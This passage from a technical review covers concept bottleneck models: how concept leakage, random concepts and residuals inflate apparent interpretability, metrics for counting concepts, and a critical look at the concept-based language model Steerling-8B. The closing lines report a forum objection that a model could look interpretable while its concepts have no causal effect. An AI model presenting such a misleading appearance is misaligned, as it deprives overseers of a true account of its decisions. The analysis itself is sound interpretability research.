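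They distinguish three causes. Noise or blur can alter the concept scores without changing the concepts in the image. A new background can change which concepts are present, and the head may have learned to depend on the old ones. Finally, the concept set may lack a concept that the new images require.

Their method, CONDA, addresses each cause in a separate step, using only unlabelled test images. It first adjusts the concept directions so that the scores for each class are distributed as they were in the original data, then retrains the head, and finally adds new concept directions with a small head of their own. CONDA raised accuracy by up to 28% and brought the CBMs to the same level as zero-shot classifiers and linear probes on the same frozen backbone. A stricter test would let the linear probe adapt to the unlabelled images as well. CONDA learns the new directions rather than taking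 them from a person's list, so someone still has to work out what they mean.

The choice of concepts affects robustness too. Prasse and colleagues took models trained on ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet-R, which depicts 200 of the same classes in paintings, embroidery and comics. DN-CBM's error rose from 16.4% to 55.2%, while that of the best DCBM rose less, from 22.2% to 44.6%. The comparison did not include a linear probe, so it doesn't show whether either CBM was more robust than a black box.

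Sometimes a person can repair the model without new data. Rao and colleagues trained DN-CBM to separate land birds from water birds, using training images in which every bird appeared in its usual surroundings. They limited the model to five concepts per class, and those for water birds included "gull" and "ducks", but also "beach" and "canoeing". Before editing, the model recognised only 57.5% of water birds photographed on land. When they deleted every concept that did not refer to a bird, that figure rose to 71.3%, and accuracy on land birds over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%. Accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings fell by less than 2 points.

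## How few concepts are enough?

The models built without concept labels used from eight to more than 8,000 concepts. More concepts give a person more to read. The test with random mixtures of features also showed that a model with enough concepts can match its black box even if none of them means anything. High accuracy is therefore good evidence that the concepts are meaningful only when the model uses few of them.

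### Random concepts work in large numbers

Suppose a backbone turns each image into a vector z of n features. Instead of training a concept layer, draw K directions at random from a normal distribution and make them the rows of a matrix W. The "concept" scores are then c = Wz. If K is at least n, the matrix WᵀW is invertible with probability 1, so the pseudo-inverse W⁺ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ undoes W. For any linear classifier with weights w and bias b, this gives:

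W⁺W = (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀW = I

wᵀz + b = wᵀW⁺Wz + b = (wᵀW⁺)c + b

A head with weights wᵀW⁺ therefore produces exactly the same scores as the direct classifier. CBM-zero keeps its black box's accuracy for much the same reason.

Here is an example with two features. Suppose the direct classifier's score for a species is 3z₁ − 2z₂, and give two random directions nonsense names:

"pizza" = 2z₁ + z₂

"umbrella" = z₁ + z₂

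The head can then use 5 × "pizza" − 7 × "umbrella", which simplifies to 3z₁ − 2z₂. For an image with z = (2, 1), the concept scores are 5 and 3, and the head computes 25 − 21 = 4, the same as the direct classifier. The head can't match the direct classifier with "pizza" alone, because images with z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 2) both score 2 on "pizza", but the direct classifier gives them 3 and −4.

With fewer directions than features, the head can only approximate the direct classifier. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a limit on the average squared error of its scores:

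error ≤ λ (1 − K/n) ‖w‖²

Here λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The limit decreases linearly with K and reaches zero at K = n. With 512 features, 256 random directions halve the limit.

Experiments with random words follow the same pattern. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) made each nonsense concept from one to five random English words, then used CLIP to score how well images from the CUB bird dataset matched it. With 512 concepts, random words were as accurate as bird attributes written by GPT-3. Their accuracy fell slightly with 256 concepts and sharply with 64.

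Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" did worse than random phrases when the model used many of them, but better when it used few. Yan and colleagues explain that random phrases have nearly perpendicular vectors in CLIP's space, so together they preserve most of an image's features. The vectors for phrases about wings point in similar directions, so they carry much of the same information.

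*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* found that learned concepts gave only marginally higher accuracy than the same number of random directions. Arranging the concepts in a hierarchy helps somewhat. A hierarchical model in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gained less from random concepts than a flat CBM with the same budget, but it still reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random concepts, where guessing would give 10%.

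### Counting the concepts a model uses

These results led researchers to compare CBMs using a fixed number of concepts. Yan and colleagues limited the total by training a few vectors to classify the birds while staying close to CLIP's text vectors, then replacing each vector with the nearest attribute from GPT-3's list. With 32 attributes for all 200 species, their model scored 60.3%, compared with 65.2% for 312 attributes.

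Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts the head uses for each label. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero head weights per label:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in the head) / (number of labels)

The number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of concepts a model's final layer uses per class. If it uses two concepts for crows, three for gulls and seven for sparrows, the NEC is 12/3 = 4. "VLG-CBM: Training Concept Bottleneck Models with Vision-Language Guidance" recommends comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts. It also averages accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

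Limiting the number of concepts per species can give very different results from limiting the number in the whole model. With an NEC of 5, a sparse head can use a different five concepts for each species. In Yan and colleagues' model, every species uses every concept, so the same NEC leaves only five concepts in the whole model. Srivastava and colleagues found that this reduced the model's accuracy on the birds to 3.6%.

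The next table shows task accuracy at an NEC of 5. The untrained layer consists of random directions. VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues' own model, learns its concepts from an object detector's labels.

| Task and backbone | Untrained layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
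| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

Limiting a model to a few concepts usually separates real concepts from random ones, but not always. On the ResNet-18 trained on birds, random directions beat label-free CBM by 15 points. That network has learned to group its features by species, which probably explains why five random mixtures of them are so informative. An accuracy of 69% at an NEC of 5 is therefore not evidence that the concepts are meaningful on this backbone.

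A model must also be trained with the limit on concepts in place. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained without a limit and kept only the five largest weights for each bird species. This changed 49% of label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. Showing only the top five concepts would have left out much of what decided those predictions.

De Santis and colleagues object that NEC is too strict when there are few labels. With seven types of skin lesion, an NEC of 5 allows at most 35 concepts in the whole model, but a single label can cover images that look very different and need different concepts. Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) avoids this problem by counting only the concepts that account for a share τ of each decision, usually 95%.

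Suppose a head has six nonzero weights for "pineapple", covering whole fruit, peeled fruit and fruit in a field. In a photograph of peeled fruit, "yellow rings" contributes 6.0, "syrup" contributes 3.6 and the other four contribute 0.1 each. The two largest contributions make up 9.6 of the total of 10, so NCC counts two concepts for this decision, while NEC would count all six. If τ is 100%, NCC also counts every nonzero weight, provided no score is exactly zero.

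Switching from an NEC of 5 to an NCC of 5 raised the accuracy of De Santis and colleagues' model by 3.4 points on skin lesions, but by only about 1 point on birds and ImageNet, which have many more labels. The looser limit also lets in more concepts, and at an NCC of 5 the bird model uses 271 of its 278 concepts somewhere in the head. Each decision has a short explanation, but anyone checking the whole model would have to examine nearly every concept.

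### Taking concepts from the black box

Mechanistic CBM, a model by De Santis and colleagues, is designed to be accurate with few concepts. Its concepts come from patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in the features of a trained black-box model.

De Santis and colleagues discard patterns that rarely occur, as long as this barely affects the black box's predictions from the reconstructed features. To name each remaining pattern, they give GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the inactive images closely resemble the active ones, so the name has to be specific. They then merge patterns with nearly identical names.

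A name produced this way is only a guess about what the pattern detects. De Santis and colleagues therefore have GPT-4.1 label each named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images. They train a new concept layer on those labels instead of using the autoencoder's activations as concept scores. Naming and labelling cost about $0.16 per concept, or roughly $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts.

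The table gives task accuracy at an NCC of 5 and averaged over the six budgets from 5 to 30.

| Task | Black box | Mechanistic CBM, NCC 5 | Mechanistic CBM, average | Label-free CBM, NCC 5 | Label-free CBM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 58.1% | 71.1% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC2018) | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 61.4% | 67.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 62.2% | 69.1% |

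With about five concepts per decision, Mechanistic CBM is 3.0 points behind its black box on birds, 4.0 on ImageNet and 6.6 on skin lesions. When results with more concepts are included in the average, the gap is 2.5 points on birds and ImageNet and 3.9 on skin lesions. Using more concepts per decision therefore narrows the gap, especially on skin lesions, but doesn't close it.

Label-free CBM's accuracy depends much more on how many concepts it can use. On birds, it is 18.6 points behind the black box at an NCC of 5 and 5.6 points behind on average. Allowing more concepts can also hide their poor quality. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model that gave vaguer names and poorer labels, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 15.4 points at an NCC of 5, but by only 4.9 on average.

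Even a small budget may not expose them if information about the label enters through the training data. In the original VLG-CBM, a language model lists concepts for each class, and the object detector looks for each concept only in images of the classes it was listed for. If "red shoulders" is listed for only one species, only images of that species can be positive examples, so learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species.

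De Santis and colleagues tested this by replacing the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM came close to the black box's accuracy with an NCC of only about 1.5, whether its concepts were real or random. So VLG-CBM's 75.8% accuracy at an NEC of 5 is not evidence that five meaningful concepts per species are enough, even though it is less than a point below a black box's 76.7%.

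When the detector looked for every concept in every image, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts. In the same test, Mechanistic CBM was clearly more accurate with real concepts than with random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but accuracy was similar from an NCC of about 10. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that random words still give far better accuracy than guessing even at a low NCC, so limiting NCC reduces leakage but doesn't remove it.

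### Adding one concept at a time

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces both the total number of concepts and the number used for each decision. Its method, AnyBottle, needs a frozen backbone, a large pool of unnamed concepts from a sparse autoencoder, and a black-box model called the teacher. For images, the pool has 8,192 concepts. The teacher is a small two-layer network trained on the same frozen features.

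The method builds the set of concepts in rounds:

1. **Measure the remaining error.** A least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs from the concepts chosen so far. The difference between the fit and the teacher's outputs is the residual R.
2. **Find what the concepts miss.** For the images with the largest residuals, the method locates patches that matter to the teacher but not to the current concept model. Concepts active in those patches become candidates.
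3. **Add the best candidate.** Each candidate j has a vector cⱼ of activations, one for each image. The method adds the candidate with the highest value of ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖.
4. **Retrain and repeat.** The head learns to use the enlarged set. The rounds end when the model is close enough to the teacher or stops improving.

Suppose the residuals for one label on four images are 3, 3, −3 and −3. A concept for a toothed chain is active only in the first two images, so its activations are (1, 1, 0, 0) and its value is 6/√2, or about 4.2. A concept for a handle is active in the first three, so its value is 3/√3, or about 1.7, and the method adds the toothed chain instead. A concept equally active in all four images would have a value of zero because it doesn't distinguish them. In the real experiment on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AnyBottle added a toothed-chain concept in round 11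 and became better at recognising chainsaws.

A final training stage uses nested dropout. Each step keeps a random number of concepts from the start of the list and sets the rest to zero. The head learns to work with any number of concepts, as long as they come in the order the method added them. A user can then let the model stop adding concepts once it reaches a given confidence. It needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

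The next table gives the total number of concepts and the gap to the teacher in balanced accuracy, which weights every label equally. The last two columns show the results when Stammer and colleagues added concepts from the pool at random.

| Dataset | Labels | Concepts | Gap (points) | Concepts, random choice | Gap, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 10 | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
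| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

On every dataset except skin lesions, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on the full dictionary. This range is based only on the concepts active in the probe, not all 8,192 in the dictionary. On skin lesions, AnyBottle used about half as many concepts as the probe and was more accurate.

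On the first five datasets, models using a few hundred concepts picked at random from the pool also came within 1.4 points of the teacher. Careful selection made those models smaller but hardly changed their accuracy. It improved accuracy substantially only on skin lesions, where it cut the gap from 11.7 points to 2.2.

The black-box teacher uses the same frozen features as AnyBottle, so, like a linear probe, it is probably easier to match than a network fine-tuned for the task.

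The method also works on text. For AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, the features came from Gemma-2-2B, a frozen language model. AnyBottle reached 90.4% accuracy with about 94 concepts, while the probe used 31,477 for the same accuracy. On sentences from medical abstracts, AnyBottle scored 76.0% with 100 concepts, compared with 73.6% for a probe with 25,893.

These results depend on a good teacher, because AnyBottle uses the teacher's outputs to learn which concepts to add. In another test on AG News, the teacher was a smaller language model that answered a question about each article's topic. AnyBottle chose 30 concepts and scored 70.5%. A probe trained on the smaller model's full dictionary scored 88.3%, so the features contained much more information than the teacher used.

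### One score for accuracy and size

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine accuracy and the total number of concepts in a single measure, concept-efficient accuracy (CEA). It starts from the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish all the labels. For l labels, this is k = log₂ l, rounded up. A model with m concepts then has:

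CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β

The exponent β sets the penalty for extra concepts, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.25. A model that uses only k concepts receives no penalty.

For 200 bird species, k is 8. A model with 512 concepts has log₈ 512 = 3, so its accuracy is divided by 3^0.25, or about 1.32. If it is 70% accurate, its CEA is 53%. A model with 8,192 concepts needs an accuracy of about 77% for the same CEA. A gain of about 7 points in accuracy therefore offsets using 16 times as many concepts, and the size of this trade-off depends entirely on β. The measure also fails for tasks with two labels, because k is then 1 and logarithms to base 1 don't exist. Reporting accuracy and concept count separately is more informative.

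Zhao and colleagues' model, PS-CBM, merges concepts whose CLIP scores rise and fall together across images, so "two wings" can serve both birds and aeroplanes. Across eleven datasets, PS-CBM used 545 concepts on average and scored 78.3%. DN-CBM scored 77.3% with 8,192 concepts, and linear probes on the same frozen CLIP backbone averaged 76.3%.

This is a large saving in concepts, but PS-CBM's concept labels have the same weakness as those of the original VLG-CBM. An image can count as showing a concept only if the concept belongs to the image's class. The model may also keep concepts that belong to a single class. Accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed one such concept per class instead of none, and levelled off after two. A concept that is positive for only one class can act as a label for that class, so some of PS-CBM's accuracy may not come from what its concepts describe.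 Testing the model with random concept names would show how much.

### Which tasks need many concepts

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how accuracy grows with the number of human-labelled concepts. They rank the concepts before training. The next concept is always the one with the highest value of:

I(c; y) − average of I(c; s) over the concepts s already chosen

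The first term measures how much the concept tells us about the label, and the second measures how much it overlaps with the concepts already chosen. After "red breast", for example, "red chest" adds almost nothing, so "beak shape" may come next. Several heads of one network are then trained together, with one head using the first 8 concepts, another the first 16, another the first 24, and so on.

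| Concepts used | Birds (CUB) | Objects (LAD) | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 7.8% | 79.4% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 14.6% | 79.5% |
| 32 | 71.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 67.3% | – |
| All | 73.2% (112) | 97.9% (256) | 79.6% (40) |

The face task has only two answers, whether or not annotators marked a person as attractive, and eight concepts give nearly the same accuracy as 40. The bird task needs about 32 concepts. LAD, a dataset of images labelled with attributes, needs at least 128, which give 94.6% accuracy.

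For the birds, the remaining errors come mainly from mispredicted concepts, not from having too few. When Chen and colleagues corrected the first 16 concepts, accuracy rose to 88.7%, and correcting the first 32 raised it to 98.5%. Adding the other 80 predicted concepts raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. The 73% plateau is well below the 82.5% that Koh and colleagues' black box reached with the same type of backbone. So 32 concepts are enough to match the full concept model but not a strong black box.

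Chen and colleagues also argue that when concepts are ranked, the number a user must check grows only logarithmically with the size of the set. Their theorem requires the chance of needing each further level of concepts to fall fast enough. If each level doubles the number of concepts, that chance must halve each time. They report a factor of 0.96 on the birds. If that is the factor per doubling, their theorem implies almost linear growth.

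The number of labels doesn't reliably predict how many concepts a task needs. AnyBottle used 166 concepts for 102 kinds of flower but 447 for seven kinds of skin lesion, although three yes-or-no concepts could in principle distinguish seven labels. It needed 135 concepts to reach even 90% of its final accuracy on skin lesions. Stammer and colleagues attribute the high number of concepts to a difficult, unbalanced dataset and a weak teacher model.

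The concept pool was also a poor fit for medical images, because the autoencoder had learned from general photographs. When the autoencoder had no further training on skin lesions, AnyBottle scored 12.4 points below the teacher. De Santis and colleagues started from a network trained on skin lesions and needed only 73 concepts to come within about 4 points of their black box in balanced accuracy, averaged over budgets. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but they suggest that a backbone trained for the task can greatly reduce the number of concepts needed.

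Hard (yes-or-no) concepts can also require a larger set, because each one carries less information than a graded activation. When Stammer and colleagues replaced graded activations with hard concepts, the number of concepts rose from 34 to 90 on Imagenette and from 166 to 335 on flowers, but only from 76 to 79 on the mixture of animals and machines.

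## Can concept-based language models keep up with ordinary ones?

The models discussed so far choose one label from a fixed list, such as 200 bird species. A language model that writes text has to choose again at every position, from a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling-8B, the largest concept-based language model, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. In principle, 17 yes-or-no concepts could distinguish that many tokens, but they wouldn't be concepts a person would recognise. Knowing that a passage is about cooking makes "salt" more likely than "senate", but it isn't enough to predict whether the next word is "salt", "the" or "and". The next word also depends on grammar, spelling and facts, which no short list of concepts covers.

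*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues, ICLR 2025) was an earlier step. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT to define concepts for particular text-classification datasets, such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles. Guide Labs, the company that built Steerling-8B, considers such lists far too narrow for a model that must also handle code, mathematics and scientific writing.

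### Small models that use only named concepts

Barbiero and colleagues measured how much a list of concepts leaves out by training five small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. All five models have a GPT-2-style backbone and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. One is an ordinary model, one predicts each token from 623 named concepts alone, and three combine those concepts with different kinds of residual.

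They compared the models by perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The model with concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of the ordinary one. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so the concept-only model's average loss was more than 2.3 nats higher (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

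Adding a residual closed most of the gap. Both the model with an unrestricted residual and the one that imitates Steerling came within a small factor of the ordinary model's perplexity. Barbiero and colleagues report that models built on their theory, with an isolated residual, match ordinary ones. But as with the bird models, a model with a residual uses more weights than the ordinary model.

### How Steerling-8B splits a token's score

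Steerling-8B has 8.4 billion parameters, according to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). Its backbone turns the text so far into a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, the output layer multiplies h by a vector W for each token to get that token's score. Steerling first writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 supervised concepts, which had names before training began. Each concept has its own vector, and the model adds these vectors together in proportion to how active each concept is. The second part, û, does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

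score of y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose the text is "Should I put all my savings into one" and the candidate token is "stock". With invented numbers, the score might break down as follows:

| Part | Activation | Effect on "stock" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Investing" (supervised) | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| "Risk" (supervised) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| An unnamed concept (discovered) | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
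| Residual | – | – | 1.0 |
| Total | | | 8.0 |

If a user switches off "investing" and leaves the other parts as they are, the score falls by exactly 3.6, to 4.4.

A table with a separate weight for every supervised concept and token would have 3.4 billion entries. Steerling instead stores 4,096 numbers per concept, about 138 million in all, and calculates a concept's effect on a token when needed. Nobody could read the effect of every concept on every token, but a single prediction involves far fewer effects. After mid-training, a second and much smaller round of training, the model uses at most 32 supervised and 128 discovered concepts for each token.

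The split is exact because the model calculates the residual by subtracting k̂ and û from h. The three parts would add up to h even if the concept vectors were random, so the exact split reveals little about the concepts. CBM-zero's perfect accuracy had the same weakness. Because of the residual, Steerling has no true bottleneck, and only its training gives the concepts a real share of the score.

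### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs built its concept library with an automated system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Atlas then grouped similar tags into concepts, named them with a language model, and trained a smaller model to label the whole corpus of about 11 billion passages. Nearly all the concepts describe content, and science makes up the largest share at 38%. About 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and 8 relate to AI alignment.

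The resulting labels are rough. When Guide Labs had a language model rate them on new passages, they averaged 2.94 on a scale where 2 means the concept is weakly present and 3 means moderately present. They also apply to a whole passage, typically around 150 tokens, without marking which words express the concept. Training therefore combines the concept's activations k₁, k₂ and so on across the passage:

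P(concept appears) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If the activation is 0.5 at two tokens and zero everywhere else, the probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The concept loss compares this probability with the passage's label.

Other features of the training limit what the unnamed parts can do. The discovered concepts learn to reconstruct what the labelled concepts leave out of h, and a penalty discourages overlap between the two sets. Training also drops the residual at random, 10% of the time at first and 30% during mid-training, so that the model can't rely on it completely.

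To limit leakage, Guide Labs gave the output layer the labelled concept values instead of the predicted ones. It always did this at the start of training, did it half the time later on, and had stopped by the end of mid-training. In a smaller test, it phased out the labelled values completely during main training. Benchmark performance stayed the same, but the score for how well concepts matched their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, so a language model can evidently keep its abilities while its concepts lose much of their meaning.

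### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model had named the concepts, so Guide Labs ran a study to check whether the names made sense to people. For each concept, it listed the words that are unusually common in passages labeled with it. Nine people saw these lists without the original names, wrote their own names and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. Across 100 concepts, 55% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17% were 1 or 2.

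In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists, without knowing where each name came from. The study collected 1,025 ratings across 34 concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject hierarchy | 2.08 |

Atlas's names beat the participants' names in 62% of paired comparisons. This is good evidence that its naming method works, although the comparisons covered only 34 concepts, or 0.1% of the library, and some need expert knowledge to judge.

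The study tested names against words in the training text, not against Steerling itself. To test Steerling, Guide Labs took the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most and asked a language model to rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means many of the tokens are off-topic and 4 means they mostly fit.

### The cost in parameters

The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. From the sizes Guide Labs gives, that is about 330 million weights, 276 million of them for the supervised concepts. There are three times as many discovered concepts, but they need only the remaining weights because their vectors are built from 256 shared directions.

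The module's share of the model shrinks as models grow. With a fixed library, the module grows in proportion to the width of the hidden state, while the backbone grows with the number of layers times the square of that width. In Guide Labs' experiments, the module is 89% of the smallest model, which has a 9-million-weight backbone, and 12% of a model with a 1.5-billion-weight backbone. Guide Labs expects it to be under 1% of a frontier model.

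Concepts therefore slightly increase the total number of weights in a large language model. They also don't reduce the number of trained weights, because Guide Labs trained the backbone and the concept module together from scratch.

### The cost in loss

Guide Labs trained four families of models to find out whether concepts hold back larger models more than small ones. Two were autoregressive models, which predict one token at a time. The other two used causal diffusion, Steerling's method, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Only one family of each type had a concept module.

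Guide Labs varied the size of the models at each of four compute budgets per family and estimated the lowest loss possible at each budget. It then fitted a curve to show how this loss L falls as the compute C increases:

L = a × C^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster. A second, more flexible curve estimated the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute and data.

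| Family | α | Irreducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

Guide Labs concludes that concepts impose a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale. It reports this penalty as shifts in the fitted exponents (−0.010 for autoregressive models and −0.019 for diffusion models), not as extra nats.

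Taken literally, these exponents imply that the gap in loss between models with and without concepts shrinks as compute grows, rather than staying fixed. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss of an ordinary autoregressive model by 13% and that of one with concepts by 15%. For diffusion models, the reductions are 12% and 15%. Guide Labs suggests that the smallest concept models start at a disadvantage because the fixed library takes up so much of their capacity. Larger models would then seem to improve unusually fast as this disadvantage fades.

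The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. The estimates of irreducible loss are also implausible. They are about 0.7 nats lower for the concept models, but this loss should mostly reflect how unpredictable text is, which doesn't depend on whether the model has a concept module.

The compute budgets Guide Labs lists also span a factor of only about 50, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, though it describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², nearly 250 times the largest of these budgets. The flexible curve predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The difference of 0.11 nats, or about 12% in perplexity, is the error of the forecast, not the increase in loss caused by using concepts. Measuring that increase at Steerling's size would require an ordinary model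 of the same size trained on the same data, which Guide Labs did not train.

An earlier comparison also found a small loss of accuracy. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) paired models with and without concepts at three sizes for each type. The paired models had nearly the same average accuracy on five benchmarks throughout training. Both experiments support the claim that the loss doesn't grow across small and medium-sized models, but neither shows what happens at 8 billion parameters and above.

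### Steerling against other models of its size

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. The table separates the two benchmarks that test mathematics from the five that test general knowledge and common sense.

| Model | Training compute | Five general tests | GSM8K (maths) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 61.8% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
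| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 64.0% | 13.1% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 64.3% | 17.4% | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 66.1% | 70.3% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 76.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 70.4% | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 71.1% | 48.7% | 60.0% |

Steerling's 51.6% is 6.2 points below the other six models' average of 57.8%. That is 11% lower in relative terms, which is what Guide Labs means by "within about 10%". The result is respectable for a model that used at most half as much compute as its nearest competitors.

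Guide Labs also says that Steerling beats the models with comparable compute budgets. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but only because of its maths results, as both do better on the five general tests. Mid-training on a mixture that included maths problems had raised Steerling's GSM8K score from 14.0% to 44.4%. LLaDA is the closest match, since it is also a diffusion model and used about twice Steerling's compute, and it is 10 points ahead of Steerling.

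The models also differ in their data and training methods, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of using concepts. Some of Steerling's problems had causes other than concepts. Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell about a quarter from its peak during the main training. Guide Labs blames a schedule that eventually masked most of the input. In mid-training, the company dropped that schedule and added better data, and the score rose from 29.8% to 46.4%.

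### How much of a prediction has a name?

Guide Labs says in its model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that over 84% of each token's score comes from concepts. The later report puts the figure at 87.6%. This is the size of the contributions from k̂ and û divided by the size of all three parts, so it counts supervised and discovered concepts together.

In the "stock" example, supervised concepts contribute 4.6 points, the discovered concept 2.4 and the residual 1.0. The concept share is therefore 7.0/8.0, or 87.5%. It would be the same if supervised concepts contributed 0.6 and discovered ones 6.4, so Guide Labs' figure can't show how much of a prediction comes from concepts named in advance.

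People can name some discovered concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for typing errors. A language model needs such details, and a list of topics leaves them out. But someone still has to interpret each concept, as with the unnamed concepts from sparse autoencoders in image models.

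A small residual can also determine the answer. Suppose "stock" and "fund" each get 7.0 points from concepts, but "stock" gets 1.0 from the residual and "fund" gets 0.5. "Stock" then wins by 8.0 to 7.5 entirely because of the residual.

Guide Labs tested the residual in two ways, with different results. Removing it from the finished Steerling model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But a model with a 1.5-billion-weight backbone had a much higher loss when trained without a residual than when trained with one. Without the residual, its accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model picks the best of four continuations, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual and 25% for guessing.

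The finished model had been trained to work without its residual, which may explain why it performed better without it. Multiple-choice benchmarks also leave more room for error, since the model only has to rank a few answers, not predict every word. The loss is the more relevant measure for writing text.

The second result is harder to reconcile with Ismail and colleagues' models, which had no residual and still nearly matched ordinary ones. They describe giving each discovered concept its own vector, whereas the later test used vectors built from 256 shared directions. Guide Labs found that sharing directions, which saves weights, reduced the concepts' share of the score from about 90% to 80%. The residual may therefore have mattered more in the later test because the discovered concepts were less flexible.

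### The 500 concepts

Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling's supervised concepts separately. They calculated how the concept-based hidden state responds to small changes in the input, and how much of that response the most active concepts account for. Their score is 0 when these concepts account for all of the response and 1 when they account for none. With about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the supervised ones, the score fell below 0.1. The score was above 0.8 when they tested the written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, against its predictions.

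Their conclusion that Steerling's predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 supervised concepts is too broad, because they left the discovered concepts out of the calculation and seem to have left out the residual as well. When they switched off all but 16 supervised concepts, those 16 accounted for the entire response, which could not happen if the residual were still supplying the rest of the hidden state. The result shows that relatively few concepts matter within the supervised part of the model, but not how much that part contributes to a prediction.

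Even 500 concepts are too many for a person to check. Keeping only 16 made the model's predictions worse, so Barbiero and colleagues do not recommend using so few in practice.

### Could the model only look interpretable?

In *Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, simulus objects to training a model's internal activations to match labelled concepts, because the model could then appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

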